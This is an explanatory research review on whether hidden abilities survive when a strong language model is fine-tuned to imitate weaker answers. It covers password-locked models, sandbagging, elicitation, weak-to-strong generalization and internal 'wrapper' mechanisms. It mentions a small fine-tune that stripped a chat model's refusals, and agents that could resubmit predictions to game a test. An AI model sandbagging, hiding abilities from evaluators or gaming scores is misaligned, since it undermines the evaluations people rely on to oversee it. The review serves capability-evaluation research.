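# Whether hidden capabilities survive fine-tuning a model to imitate weaker behaviour

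## What it means for a capability to survive

Weak imitation training means fine-tuning a strong language model on answers from a weaker model or a person, so that it learns to answer as the weaker source does. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of maths problems. A developer fine-tunes it on the answers of a second model, which solves 20%, and runs the test again. The score is now 20%.

That second score shows how the model answers these problems, in this format, after this training, but not what happened to the ability behind the first score. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes three things that fine-tuning might do to an ability that a developer wants a model to stop using. The model may learn a small transformation on top of the ability, so the old computation still runs but a later step changes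 its result. The training may delete the ability. Or it may amplify another ability that can handle the same inputs, leaving the old one unused. The maths model would score 20% whether it still works out the right answer and spoils it at the end, can no longer work it out, or has switched to the kind of shallow guess that a small model makes.

A matching score also doesn't prove that the model copies the weak one closely, since two models can each solve a different fifth of the problems. In *AI Sandbagging*, Van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) got models to hit chosen scores on a test, but had only "mediocre success" in making a model give the answers a weaker model would give.

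### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Supervised fine-tuning takes a model that has already been through its main training and trains it further on a smaller set of prompts with target answers. For each token of a target answer the training computes a loss, which is large when the model gave that token a low probability, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, write the loss on a prompt x with answer y as

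ℓ(θ; x, y) = −log p_θ(y | x)

where θ stands for the weights. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is the number of bits it takes to encode the answer using the model's own predictions. An answer to which the model gives probability one half costs one bit, and an answer with probability 1/64 costs six.

On average, this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the distribution of answers in the data. If 80% of the target answers are wrong, the best-fitting model makes the same errors at the same rate, because the loss doesn't measure correctness. It doesn't measure the model's earlier abilities either. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) notes that the fine-tuning objective in general doesn't require unrelated abilities to stay intact. The objective also doesn't reward removing them, as long as the model's answers match the data.

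In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of imitating target answers, a rule or a person scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring answers more probable. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) used a simple rule for maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. In one of its procedures, the model answered 640 problems per round and then trained on the 64 best answers. The method can only reinforce answers the model produces, so there is nothing correct to reinforce if the model never solves a problem, whereas a model that scores 20% supplies a usable answer one time in five.

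### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding a capability

Greenblatt and colleagues also informally distinguish what a model does from what it could do. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, which excludes any prompt that effectively supplies the capability. They give the example of translating single French words into English, where a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not. A capability is *hidden* from a developer or auditor if such a reasonable prompt exists and they do not know it, so the same capability can be hidden from an auditor but not from someone who knows the prompt.

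After its training, the maths model no longer exhibits the 60% ability. Whether it still possesses the ability depends on prompts that nobody may have tried yet, so Greenblatt and colleagues concede that it is difficult to show that a model does not possess an ability. Their definition covers only what someone could extract through a prompt, and leaves out what someone with access to the weights could easily extract by fine-tuning. If a model reaches 60% again after training on a handful of correct solutions, but no prompt can get it there, it does not possess the ability under this definition.

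*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (intervening on the model's internal activity while it runs) brings it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Under Jain and colleagues' idealised definition, a model has a capability if, for every input in the relevant domain, a simple linear readout at some layer gives the correct output, whatever the model goes on to write. By this standard, a model that computes the right answer internally and then overwrites it has the capability, even if no prompt brings it out.

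The choice between a prompting standard and a fine-tuning standard can reverse the conclusion drawn from a single experiment. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) examines models that learned to reason from repeated worked solutions and then reasoned badly after a later round of training. Forcing the models to start reasoning and nudging them along recovered 41% of the extra accuracy loss when the later round was instruction tuning, and 6.5% when it was training on bare answers. Twenty updates of training on how to reason closed 98% and 97% of the gap, respectively. After the answer-only round, the ability was therefore nearly gone by the prompting standard but nearly intact by the fine-tuning standard. The paper notes that the training had changed only a small add-on to the network and left the base weights unchanged, so some recovery was always possible in principle.

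### Persistence and relearning

Weak imitation training installs no trigger that would switch the strong behaviour back on, so a definition of survival that covers only prompts is likely to miss some of what remains. Survival can mean two things. *Behaviour persistence* means that the model still performs above the weak targets after the training, with no further intervention. If the maths model had scored 30%, part of its strong behaviour would have persisted. *Capability persistence* means that the model performs at the weak level, but the strong behaviour returns with far less effort than it would take to teach it anew. An ordinary test can detect behaviour persistence, but detecting capability persistence requires elicitation, which is any prompting, training or internal edit that tries to make a model show an ability it already has.

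Elicitation by training can be hard to interpret, because worked solutions that bring back an old ability can also teach a new one. With enough training, a model that never solved more than 20% of the problems might also reach 50%. Some researchers guard against this through their choice of training data. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), which studies the erasure of factual knowledge, retrains the altered model on paragraphs about the erased concept that contain no direct answers to the test questions. If accuracy still recovers, the paper concludes that the information was suppressed rather than removed. This precaution works better for facts than for skills, because a worked solution in algebra shows the method even when the test contains different equations. For skills, it is more informative to compare the model with a never-capable control, a similar model that never had the ability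 and receives the same elicitation.

"Far less effort" also needs a unit. One can count training examples or updates, but Donoway and colleagues propose to count information. Their excess description length, or EDL, adds up how much worse the model predicted each training answer, before learning from it, than the finished model predicts fresh ones:

EDL = Σ [ℓ(θ_{i−1}; x_i, y_i) − L_test(θ*)], summed over i = 1, …, n

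In this formula, θ_{i−1} stands for the weights just before example i, θ* for the final weights, and L_test for the average loss on new examples. Suppose the final model needs 1 bit per new answer, and the first five training answers took 6, 2, 1, 1 and 1 bits. The EDL is then 5 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 6 bits, 5 of them from the first example. A model learning the task from scratch would stay above the final rate for much longer, so its EDL would be far higher. Donoway and colleagues need such a measure because the usual ones don't distinguish a latent ability from an absent one. Both can start from the same score, and more data can raise it in either case.

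*Bits That Count*, which applies EDL to several model families and kinds of task, reports that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and that a few bits from one example can often be enough for a model to reach much of its best score. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts trainable parameters instead. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and its fully fine-tuned version, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. No one had first taught those models to answer badly, so this gap differs from the one that weak imitation training opens. Part of any quick gain may also come from the model learning the expected answer format, which Donoway and colleagues distinguish from acquiring a capability. These results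 make "far less effort" a workable criterion, but they don't settle whether a model trained to imitate weaker behaviour meets it.

A capability that survives fine-tuning at first may still be lost if training continues. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small networks on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The networks soon stopped producing the dropped rules, but their internal representations of those rules began to decay only after orders of magnitude more training steps. A finding that a capability is suppressed therefore applies to a given amount of training, and longer training on the same data might change it.

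### The recovered fraction

To compare results across tasks and models, it is convenient to put the score after elicitation on a scale from the weak score to the strong one:

recovered fraction = (score after elicitation − weak score) / (strong score − weak score)

If the maths model rises from 20% to 50% after elicitation, the recovered fraction is (50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.75. A value of 0 means no improvement over the weak level, and 1 means full recovery.

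*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the same ratio as "performance gap recovered". It applied the ratio to strong models straight after fine-tuning on a weak model's labels, with no elicitation afterwards, so in its experiments the ratio measures behaviour persistence. The top of the scale came from a copy of the strong model fine-tuned on correct labels, to approximate the model's full ability on the task. Underestimating the top of the scale inflates the ratio. If the maths model's 60% came from a careless prompt and good elicitation would have shown 70%, then the same 50% after recovery gives a ratio of 0.6 instead of 0.75. The ratio also doesn't account for how much training the recovery took. A value of 0.75 after ten training examples is good evidence that the ability survived, but after a hundred thousand it may be evidence that the training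 taught the ability again.

### Three ways to arrive at a low score

Experiments on hidden abilities often use a password-locked model. Greenblatt and colleagues train one on two sets of examples: ordinary prompts paired with a weak model's answers, and the same kind of prompt with a password around it, paired with strong answers. The password set keeps reinforcing the strong behaviour throughout training, so the experimenters can type the password to check that the ability is still there. Weak imitation training uses only the first set, so the experimenters have no such check. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty when they discuss ordinary fine-tuning, where it is not always clear whether later training reveals a hidden ability or restores a lost one.

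Damage to the weights is a different case again, and it can be a side effect of fine-tuning. *Spectral Unforgetting* reports that fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, on medical data raised its medical accuracy but drastically lowered its accuracy in mathematical reasoning, although nothing in the data was meant to make its mathematics worse. Damage can also be deliberate, as when a developer tries to erase a concept, but even then some knowledge of it may remain. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) describes erased knowledge that re-emerged when the network was trained on unrelated material.

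| | What the training data contained | Was the strong behaviour rehearsed? | What could bring it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak imitation training | Weak answers to the task, with no trigger | No | Training on good answers, rewards for correct ones, or an internal edit, if the ability survived; possibly a prompt |
| Password lock | Weak answers without the password, strong answers with it | Yes, on every prompt with the password | The password; often a few good demonstrations, or rewards |
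| Damage to the weights | Material on another subject, or material chosen to erase the ability; none at all if someone edits the weights directly | No | Repair of the weights or further training, if traces remain; otherwise teaching from the start |

The rows can overlap, because training a model to imitate weak answers also changes its weights, and a long or aggressive run may damage abilities that would otherwise only have been hidden.

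### Why a low score is weak evidence of absence

Developers test models for dangerous abilities before deciding whether to train them further or release them, and a low score counts in favour of going ahead. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Elicitation Game* that people have repeatedly drawn latent abilities out of models, sometimes long after release. The risk of relying on a low score depends on whether the ability is latent or absent. Donoway and colleagues observe that someone with limited resources may be able to bring out a latent ability with little data and computing power, whereas the barrier is higher and easier to predict if the ability has to be taught.

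A model can score misleadingly low because it is sandbagging, which van der Weij and colleagues define as strategic underperformance on an evaluation. A model trained to imitate weaker behaviour may also score low without any strategy, because it answers as it was trained to. An evaluator who sees only the score cannot distinguish the two cases.

Evaluators can even cause the problem themselves, when fine-tuning meant to reveal a model's best performance pulls it towards the level of a weaker demonstrator. In 2024 Anthropic tried to bring out Claude 3's abilities in weapons-related and cyber tasks by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that their results weaken the conclusions one can draw from such a test. When they trained password-locked models on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama but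 often stayed far below what they could do with the password.

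## How far a strong model copies weak targets

A strong model trained on weak targets often scores above the model that wrote them, as the password-locked models did after training on Llama 7B's demonstrations. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. Most study it as a small-scale version of a future problem, how to train AI systems that know more than their trainers, so they hope the strong model will not copy the weaker model's mistakes. A developer who wants to suppress an ability through imitation hopes that it will, but the same experiments are relevant to both.

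### The 2023 experiments

Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family spanning seven orders of magnitude in training compute. For each task, they fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels. The tasks were 22 language benchmarks recast as yes-or-no questions, chess puzzles in which the model writes the best next move, and reward modelling, which involves predicting which of two chatbot replies a person preferred.

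Students outscored their supervisors almost everywhere. On the language benchmarks, the recovered fraction was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess, it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when the two models were close in size. In reward modelling, it was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2.

On many of the language benchmarks, the student had little strong behaviour to lose. Burns and colleagues tried prompting alone on seven of them, and most of the pretrained models did poorly. With five labelled examples in the prompt, only the largest models came close to their fine-tuned scores. The smaller models therefore also learned from the weak labels what the task was, so part of the gain is better described as eliciting a capability than as a capability surviving.

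Chess is a closer match to weak imitation training, because the pretrained models had seen chess games and could already solve some puzzles without fine-tuning. Students with much weaker supervisors sometimes scored lower than they had before fine-tuning. The recovered fraction can be positive even when fine-tuning lowers the score. For example, a maths model whose accuracy falls from 60% to 30% after training on the answers of a model that scores 20% has a recovered fraction of 0.25.

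Burns and colleagues attribute the gains to what the student already represents. If it represents the task well, training on weak labels only needs to draw out that representation. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, gives a Bayesian version of this idea, in which the training data fit the weak model's rules of thumb better than they fit the truth, but the student starts with a higher prior on the truth. Suppose a small model judges film reviews by counting cheerful words and is right about nine reviews in ten. A large model that already represents the sentiment of a text can use that representation to match nine labels in ten. To match the remaining labels, it would also have to learn the small model's word count, which takes more training.

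Burns and colleagues could also enlarge the gain without adding any correct labels. Their auxiliary confidence loss trains the student on a mixture of the weak label and its own current verdict:

target = (1 − α) · weak label + α · student's verdict

The training target is a weighted average of the weak label, which is a probability between 0 and 1, and the student's verdict, which is its own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The verdict's weight, α, rises during the first fifth of training, up to 0.75 for the largest students. At that weight, if the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 but the student leans towards "yes", the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training reinforces the student's answer instead of its supervisor's.

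With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovered fraction on the language benchmarks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Both methods used the same weak labels, so plain fine-tuning had left much of the student's ability unused. The method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students, and it relied on knowing that "yes" and "no" were equally common in the data.

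### Replications and later results

EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models, training Llama 3 8B on labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B. Four of the 25 datasets were uninformative because every model scored almost perfectly, and the student beat its supervisor on the other 21. EleutherAI's default training included the confidence term, so this main result doesn't come from plain imitation. However, the term made little difference at this scale. It beat the ordinary loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). Relabelling the data with the trained student and training a fresh copy on the new labels didn't consistently help. EleutherAI suggests that plain training on weak labels may already bring out nearly all of the strong model's knowledge about these tasks.

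If the gain comes from what the student already represents, it should be absent early in pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students. The supervisors were models of about one billion parameters, and the students were tested on two reward-modelling tasks. Students built on roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints failed to outperform their supervisor. Later ones did, and their accuracy rose until it levelled off. All the Pythia students were the same size, so size cannot explain the difference. Students tended to perform better when a linear classifier could more reliably read the correct answer from their checkpoint's activations. For Pythia on one of the two tasks, the classifier's performance accounted for about 90% of the variation in the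 students' performance.

The gains can be small on tests without shortcuts. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat to supervise Qwen3-4B-Base in judging chat replies, maths solutions and code. They removed surface patterns that would give the answers away, and most of their baselines, which included training on weak labels, recovered about 0.2 of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on the chat data and recovered at most 0.23.

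Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then searched for better methods and reached 0.97 on the chat data within five days. One of their methods, which scored 0.93, estimates the correct answer from the student's hidden layers and gives less weight to weak labels that disagree with that estimate. Like the confidence loss, it scores well by departing from imitation. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues say made it easier to game the test. Wen and colleagues also applied another of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with production training infrastructure, and it improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise.

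### The misfit inequality

In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) use the student's disagreement with the weak labels to derive a minimum for its gain. They consider tasks whose answers are numbers. Let t be the true answers, w the weak labels and s the trained student's answers, each as a function of the input, and let E be the average over inputs. The error of the weak labels is E[(w − t)²]. The student's disagreement with them, which they call the misfit, is E[(s − w)²].

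The result assumes that the functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. It also assumes that the set contains the truth, t, and that training finds the function in the set closest to the weak labels.

Now move from s a small step λ towards t. The resulting function, s + λ(t − s), is a weighted average of s and t, so it belongs to the set and cannot be closer to w than s is:

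E[(s + λ(t − s) − w)²] ≥ E[(s − w)²]

Expanding the left side, subtracting E[(s − w)²] from both sides and dividing by λ gives

2 E[(t − s)(s − w)] + λ E[(t − s)²] ≥ 0

As λ shrinks towards zero, the second term vanishes, so E[(t − s)(s − w)] cannot be negative. The error of the weak labels can then be split up, since t − w = (t − s) + (s − w):

E[(t − w)²] = E[(t − s)²] + E[(s − w)²] + 2 E[(t − s)(s − w)]

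The last term is zero or positive. Dropping it and rearranging gives the inequality:

E[(s − t)²] ≤ E[(w − t)²] − E[(s − w)²]

The student's error is at most the weak labels' error minus the student's disagreement with them. If the weak labels have an error of 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18. The best possible error in this setting is 0, so the student has recovered at least 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.4 of the gap between the weak labels' error and the best possible error. If the disagreement is 0, the student's answers are the same as the weak labels, so its error is also 0.30 and it has recovered none of the gap.

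Disagreement with the teacher is a good sign only when the student has the better representation of the task. In synthetic tests by Charikar and colleagues, such a student's gain in accuracy almost exactly equalled the disagreement. When they swapped the roles, so that a model with a poor representation learned from one with a good representation, the disagreement matched the accuracy that the student lost.

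The fit was looser on real data. In one test, the models predicted lipophilicity, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. For all eight weak models, the student's error was higher than the weak model's error minus the disagreement. In the best case, the subtraction gave 0.90 and the student's error was 1.07. Charikar and colleagues allow for such results in a second theorem, which adds error terms for a finite sample and for a set of functions that includes a close approximation of the true function but not the true function itself.

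Fine-tuned language models depart further from the assumptions. They are usually trained with cross-entropy, a loss based on the probability of each target token, instead of squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to cross-entropy, but still for convex sets. The set is convex when training adjusts only a final linear layer under squared error, but generally not when training changes all the weights, because a single network of the same design may not be able to produce the average of two networks' outputs. For sets that are not convex, Mulgund and Pabbaraju prove a similar bound for weighted averages of k models, with an extra error that vanishes as k grows, but developers normally train only one model.

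A final linear layer may be unable to represent the correct answers. On a subset of the language benchmarks, Burns and colleagues got lower accuracy from training a linear classifier on correct labels than from fine-tuning the whole model on them.

Full fine-tuning removes that limit, but it may also let the student reproduce the weak model's answers exactly. The best fit to the weak labels then has zero disagreement with the weak model, so the inequality guarantees no gain. Any gain must come from stopping training before it reaches that fit or from having too few examples to determine it, and the basic inequality covers neither case.

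### Longer training on weak labels

Burns and colleagues similarly argue that, with unlimited examples, a student that simply fits the weak labels should imitate them perfectly and so do no better than the weak model that produced them. But their runs were short, with at most two passes through the data on the language benchmarks, five on a set of 50,000 chess puzzles and one in reward modelling.

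The strong students began to overfit to their weak supervisors' labels. In reward modelling, when the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the training data. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it was learning general patterns in its supervisor's mistakes rather than memorising individual labels.

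On the language benchmarks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the recovered fraction by 15 percentage points over training to the end. Finding that moment requires correct labels, which a developer with only weak labels doesn't have. Stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels was highest still left the student 10 points below its best. In reward modelling, stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 points.

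Yao and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 2,000 training steps. The error of students that started close to the true solution quickly fell below their supervisor's, levelled off, and then slowly rose back towards it. A student that started far from the solution never did better than its supervisor. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error that also support avoiding excessive training. A test after one pass through the weak targets may therefore find that a behaviour persists when more passes would remove it.

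### Which errors the student copies

Training length matters less when the errors in the weak targets follow no pattern. Suppose a supervisor labels 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and makes its mistakes at random. Nothing in a question reveals whether its label is wrong, so the student minimises its loss by giving the correct answer a probability of 0.8 on every question. It then scores 100% if it always picks its most probable answer, but 80% if it samples from its probabilities, so whether any strong behaviour is visible can depend on how the evaluator samples answers. If the supervisor's mistakes instead fall on every question longer than 100 words, the student can fit the labels best by answering those questions wrongly, and it scores 80% under either sampling method.

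Burns and colleagues tested both kinds of error with linear classifiers trained on a language model's activations for science questions. In one version, the supervisor used only some of the student's input features, so the student could reproduce all of its mistakes, and the student scored hardly better than the supervisor. In another, they flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the first supervisor's, and the student was far more accurate than the labels it was trained on. When they added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that the student could imitate, the student filtered out the random errors but kept the supervisor's systematic mistakes, ending up close to the supervisor's original accuracy.

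A similar difference appeared in fine-tuning on the language benchmarks. Students soon copied the errors when the wrong labels were on the longest questions, but often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random. Errors from a real weak model gave an intermediate result, in which students improved at first and copied the errors later.

Larger students agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to imitate them, but they still copied some. The students' agreement with their supervisors was often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, the two must share mistakes on at least 10%.

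A larger student also has more accuracy to lose. Overfitting was worst when the gap between supervisor and student was large, and on chess, larger students recovered a smaller fraction of that gap. Burns and colleagues got better results on chess by training a series of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before. This helped little on the language benchmarks and not at all in reward modelling.

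Another test let the student reproduce the supervisor's mistakes just by repeating what it read. Each question had an added sentence that stated the weak model's verdict and asked for the student's. The average recovered fraction fell from about 0.2 on the original questions to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046.

Burns and colleagues warn that future models may find human mistakes easy to imitate because they learn from so much human text. By the same reasoning, a student may copy a weak source more closely if it was pretrained on much of that source's writing. Full written answers might also reveal more about how the source goes wrong than yes-or-no answers. Burns and colleagues left complicated writing tasks to future work, so their results are a better guide to labels and single chess moves than to worked solutions or essays.

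### What complete copying leaves open

A student that gives exactly the weak model's answers has kept none of its own strong behaviour, but it may still have the capability. The recovered fraction and the misfit inequality can't rule this out, because both concern only the student's answers. For example, a student that has learned to repeat a verdict from the prompt may still be able to judge the question when the prompt contains no verdict.

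Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the answer from a model's frozen activations, on the final layer. In the same subset of benchmarks, the probe was right on 72% of questions when applied to the pretrained model and 78% after that model was fine-tuned on weak labels. Full fine-tuning on correct labels gave 82%. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the weakly trained student's own answers. Training on partly wrong labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the network, even where the student didn't give them.

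The probe was trained on correct labels, so its score partly reflects that training and is a limited measure of whether the students' capabilities survived fine-tuning. The students had also copied their supervisors only in part, so the test doesn't show how a probe would score after complete copying.

Yao and colleagues trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen network, so the capability would survive even if that layer copied the weak targets completely. The network beneath it stayed the same, and anyone could recover the capability by training a new layer on correct labels. Full fine-tuning might not preserve the capability, since it can also change the layers that compute the strong answer.

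## What fine-tuning changes inside the model

Full fine-tuning can change the layers that compute the strong answer, but the imitation loss doesn't require it to. Two sets of weights that give the target tokens the same probabilities have the same loss, even if only one still computes the strong answer in an early layer.

A toy network shows which setting training is likely to reach. Suppose that 100 weights, u₁ to u₁₀₀, compute an answer, and one more weight, v, passes it on:

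output = v (u₁ + u₂ + … + u₁₀₀)

All the weights start at 1, and training pushes the output to 0. Setting v to 0 moves the weights a distance of 1, while setting every u to 0 moves them a distance of 10. Gradient descent with very small steps ends close to the nearer solution. Each step reduces v² and the sum of the u² by the same amount, so when v² has fallen from 1 to 0, the sum has fallen only from 100 to 99. Each u ends at about 0.995, so the computation behind the output is almost intact.

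The argument depends on the model using more weights to compute an answer than to pass it to the output. If one weight computed the answer and a hundred passed it on, the same training would erase the computation and leave the connections intact. The model also has to produce the weak source's answers, not just withhold its own. A small change is enough if a simple rule turns strong answers into weak ones. Otherwise, the model may have to build or strengthen a different computation.

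### The wrapper experiments

Jain and colleagues looked for such small changes in models simple enough to inspect. They trained a transformer with about three million parameters on strings from an artificial grammar. The five training tasks included counting how often a letter occurs and finding the position of its sixth occurrence. They then fine-tuned the model to count the letter b and checked whether it could still count the letter a.

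In some of the fine-tuning data, the number of b's was always one more than the number of a's, so a model could count b's by counting a's and adding one. Jain and colleagues call such a small transformation on top of an old ability a *wrapper*. In one run, only 0.1% of the counting examples in pretraining had asked for b's, and the shortcut worked on every fine-tuning example. After fine-tuning, the model counted b's with 100% accuracy on test strings where the shortcut worked and 0% on strings where it didn't. On the strings where it didn't work, the model's accuracy at counting a's had fallen from 100% to 17.5%.

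Jain and colleagues looked for the wrapper by using the gradient of the loss to estimate which neurons most hindered the original task, counting a's, and then setting those neurons to zero. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate (the size of each training step), removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and reduced accuracy on the new task. They repeated the test on a network made with Tracr, a tool that converts a written program into the weights of a transformer. In this network, removing a single weight raised accuracy on the original task by over 60%, but only if the fine-tuning data had contained the shortcut. Choosing what to remove required correct counts of the a's, but setting a few neurons to zero is very unlikely to create a counting procedure.

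Linear probes gave similar results. Jain and colleagues trained a probe on the output of each of the transformer's six blocks, and in most settings the probes predicted the number of a's about as accurately after fine-tuning as before. Accuracy dropped only when they used the higher of two learning rates on a model that had rarely counted b's in pretraining.

A different prompt could also bring the old behaviour back. In another experiment, the model learned several task markers that all meant "count". One appeared with every letter in pretraining, while the others appeared only with a. After fine-tuning on b's with the first marker, the model failed to count a's when the prompt used that marker. It still counted them perfectly with the other markers if it had practised counting b's enough in pretraining.

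### Reverse fine-tuning

Jain and colleagues then retrained the altered models on the old task, which they call reverse fine-tuning. They used a lower learning rate than in the original fine-tuning, so that a quick recovery would be stronger evidence that the ability had survived. Their control was a model that had learned to count b's and had to learn to count a's.

The control needed 4,500 training steps and the higher learning rate to reach perfect accuracy. Models that had practised both letters in pretraining recovered in 100 to 1,000 steps, even when they had stopped counting a's correctly. Models that had hardly ever counted b's in pretraining took about 3,000. Needing one third fewer steps than the control is much weaker evidence that a capability survived than needing nine tenths fewer, although the control could already count another letter and so had a head start over a model that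 had never counted.

One variant comes close to weak imitation training because every training target was a wrong answer to the old task. When the prompt asked for the number of a's, the target was the number of b's. Reverse fine-tuning was about as quick as in the other experiments and quicker than in the controls, and probes could still recover the number of a's in most settings. A real weak model's answers would be less regular, with some right answers among the wrong ones.

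Jain and colleagues also tested language models with 91 million parameters, trained to write children's stories from instructions. They tried to remove the models' ability to write plot twists. The harshest method put the instruction "twist" in front of stories without one, so that the model learned to ignore it. Afterwards, 12% of its stories contained a twist, the same share as for a control model that had never seen a story with one. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the share rose to 44% or 56%, depending on the learning rate used for the removal. The control reached 31% after 30 steps and 44% after 300. By step 3,000 there was no clear difference, so a comparison made only then would have missed the earlier gap. The percentages are noisy because they come from a classifier that was right 92% of the time.

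### When the old ability degrades

How much of the old behaviour remained depended on the learning rate, the length of training and how well the model already knew the new task. The table gives Jain and colleagues' figures for accuracy at counting a's, which started at about 100%. In these runs, the fine-tuning data contained no shortcut.

| Share of counting examples in pretraining that asked for b | Learning rate in fine-tuning | Accuracy on a's after 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
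|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.00001 | 100% | 97.5% |
| 30% | 0.0001 | 98.9% | 14.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.00001 | 48.9% | 10.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001 | 9.7% | 9.5% |

These scores measure only behaviour. The Tracr networks provide better evidence of real damage. Reverse fine-tuning with even very small steps restored their original counting ability after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01, but small steps did not restore it after fine-tuning at 0.1.

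The safe learning rate also depended on the ability. Another Tracr network found the fifth-largest letter in a string by sorting the letters in one block and reading off the right one in a later block. Fine-tuning it to find a letter of a different rank, at a learning rate of 0.0001, changed the reading step but not the sorting. Rates of 0.001 and above distorted the sorting, although the counting network withstood 0.01.

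Learning rate also affects how much fine-tuning changes ordinary language models. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models with a billion parameters each on chat data and tested them on six unrelated tasks. Among models that reached the same fine-tuning loss, and so had learned the chat data equally well, those trained at higher learning rates scored lower on the unrelated tasks. Their internal activations had also rotated further from the original model's.

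Rofin and colleagues explain the difference by measuring what happens along a single training step. Doubling the size of the step roughly doubles how far the activations rotate but less than doubles the fall in loss, because the loss flattens out. A model trained in large steps therefore accumulates more rotation by the time it reaches a given loss. But they didn't try to elicit the lost performance, and information may remain readable after the activations have rotated.

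### Spurious forgetting

More recent experiments test an old ability throughout training instead of only at the end. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people and then trained it to answer questions about them. When they next trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the first group dropped from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

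Zheng and colleagues tested whether the model still held the facts by retraining it, from various points, on questions about half of the original people and then testing it on the other half. One invented person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so the retraining couldn't supply the answers about the other half. Accuracy on that half was nearly 100% after the first 150 steps of training on the new people and 96% at the end of that training. On the ordinary test, without the retraining, the model scored about 20% at the end. They conclude that the model kept the knowledge but lost what they call task alignment, its ability to apply the knowledge to a particular task.

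They report a similar reversal for safety training, with weaker evidence. Ten examples that gave Llama 2 7B Chat a new, fully obedient identity cut its rate of resisting harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%. A model might learn a general habit like refusing from ten examples even if it had never had it, so this result, unlike the birthday result, needs a comparison with a model that never learned to refuse.

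In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues propose a mechanism for such collapses. They describe each fact by a key, a vector that stands for the question, and split the key into a shared and an individual part:

k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i

Here μ is the same for all facts, e_i is specific to fact i, and α sets how much the keys have in common. The first layer turns the key of an old fact a into a hidden state h_a. Training on n new facts changes that state at the rate

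dh_a/dt = −(1/n) Σ_b (k_b · k_a) δ_b

where δ_b is the gradient of the loss on new fact b with respect to its hidden state. The individual parts of different keys are nearly at right angles to each other, so k_b · k_a is close to α for every pair. The rate is then about −α times the average of the δ_b, which doesn't depend on a, so all the old hidden states move together.

Such a shift can hide facts without mixing them up. Suppose an invented person's home town is Boston, and the model scores Boston at 5, Chicago at 3 and Lima at 2. If all the new people come from a group of cities that includes Lima but not the other two, training might add 4 points to every city in that group. Lima then scores highest, with 6, but Boston is still ahead of Chicago, and subtracting the 4 points restores the right answer.

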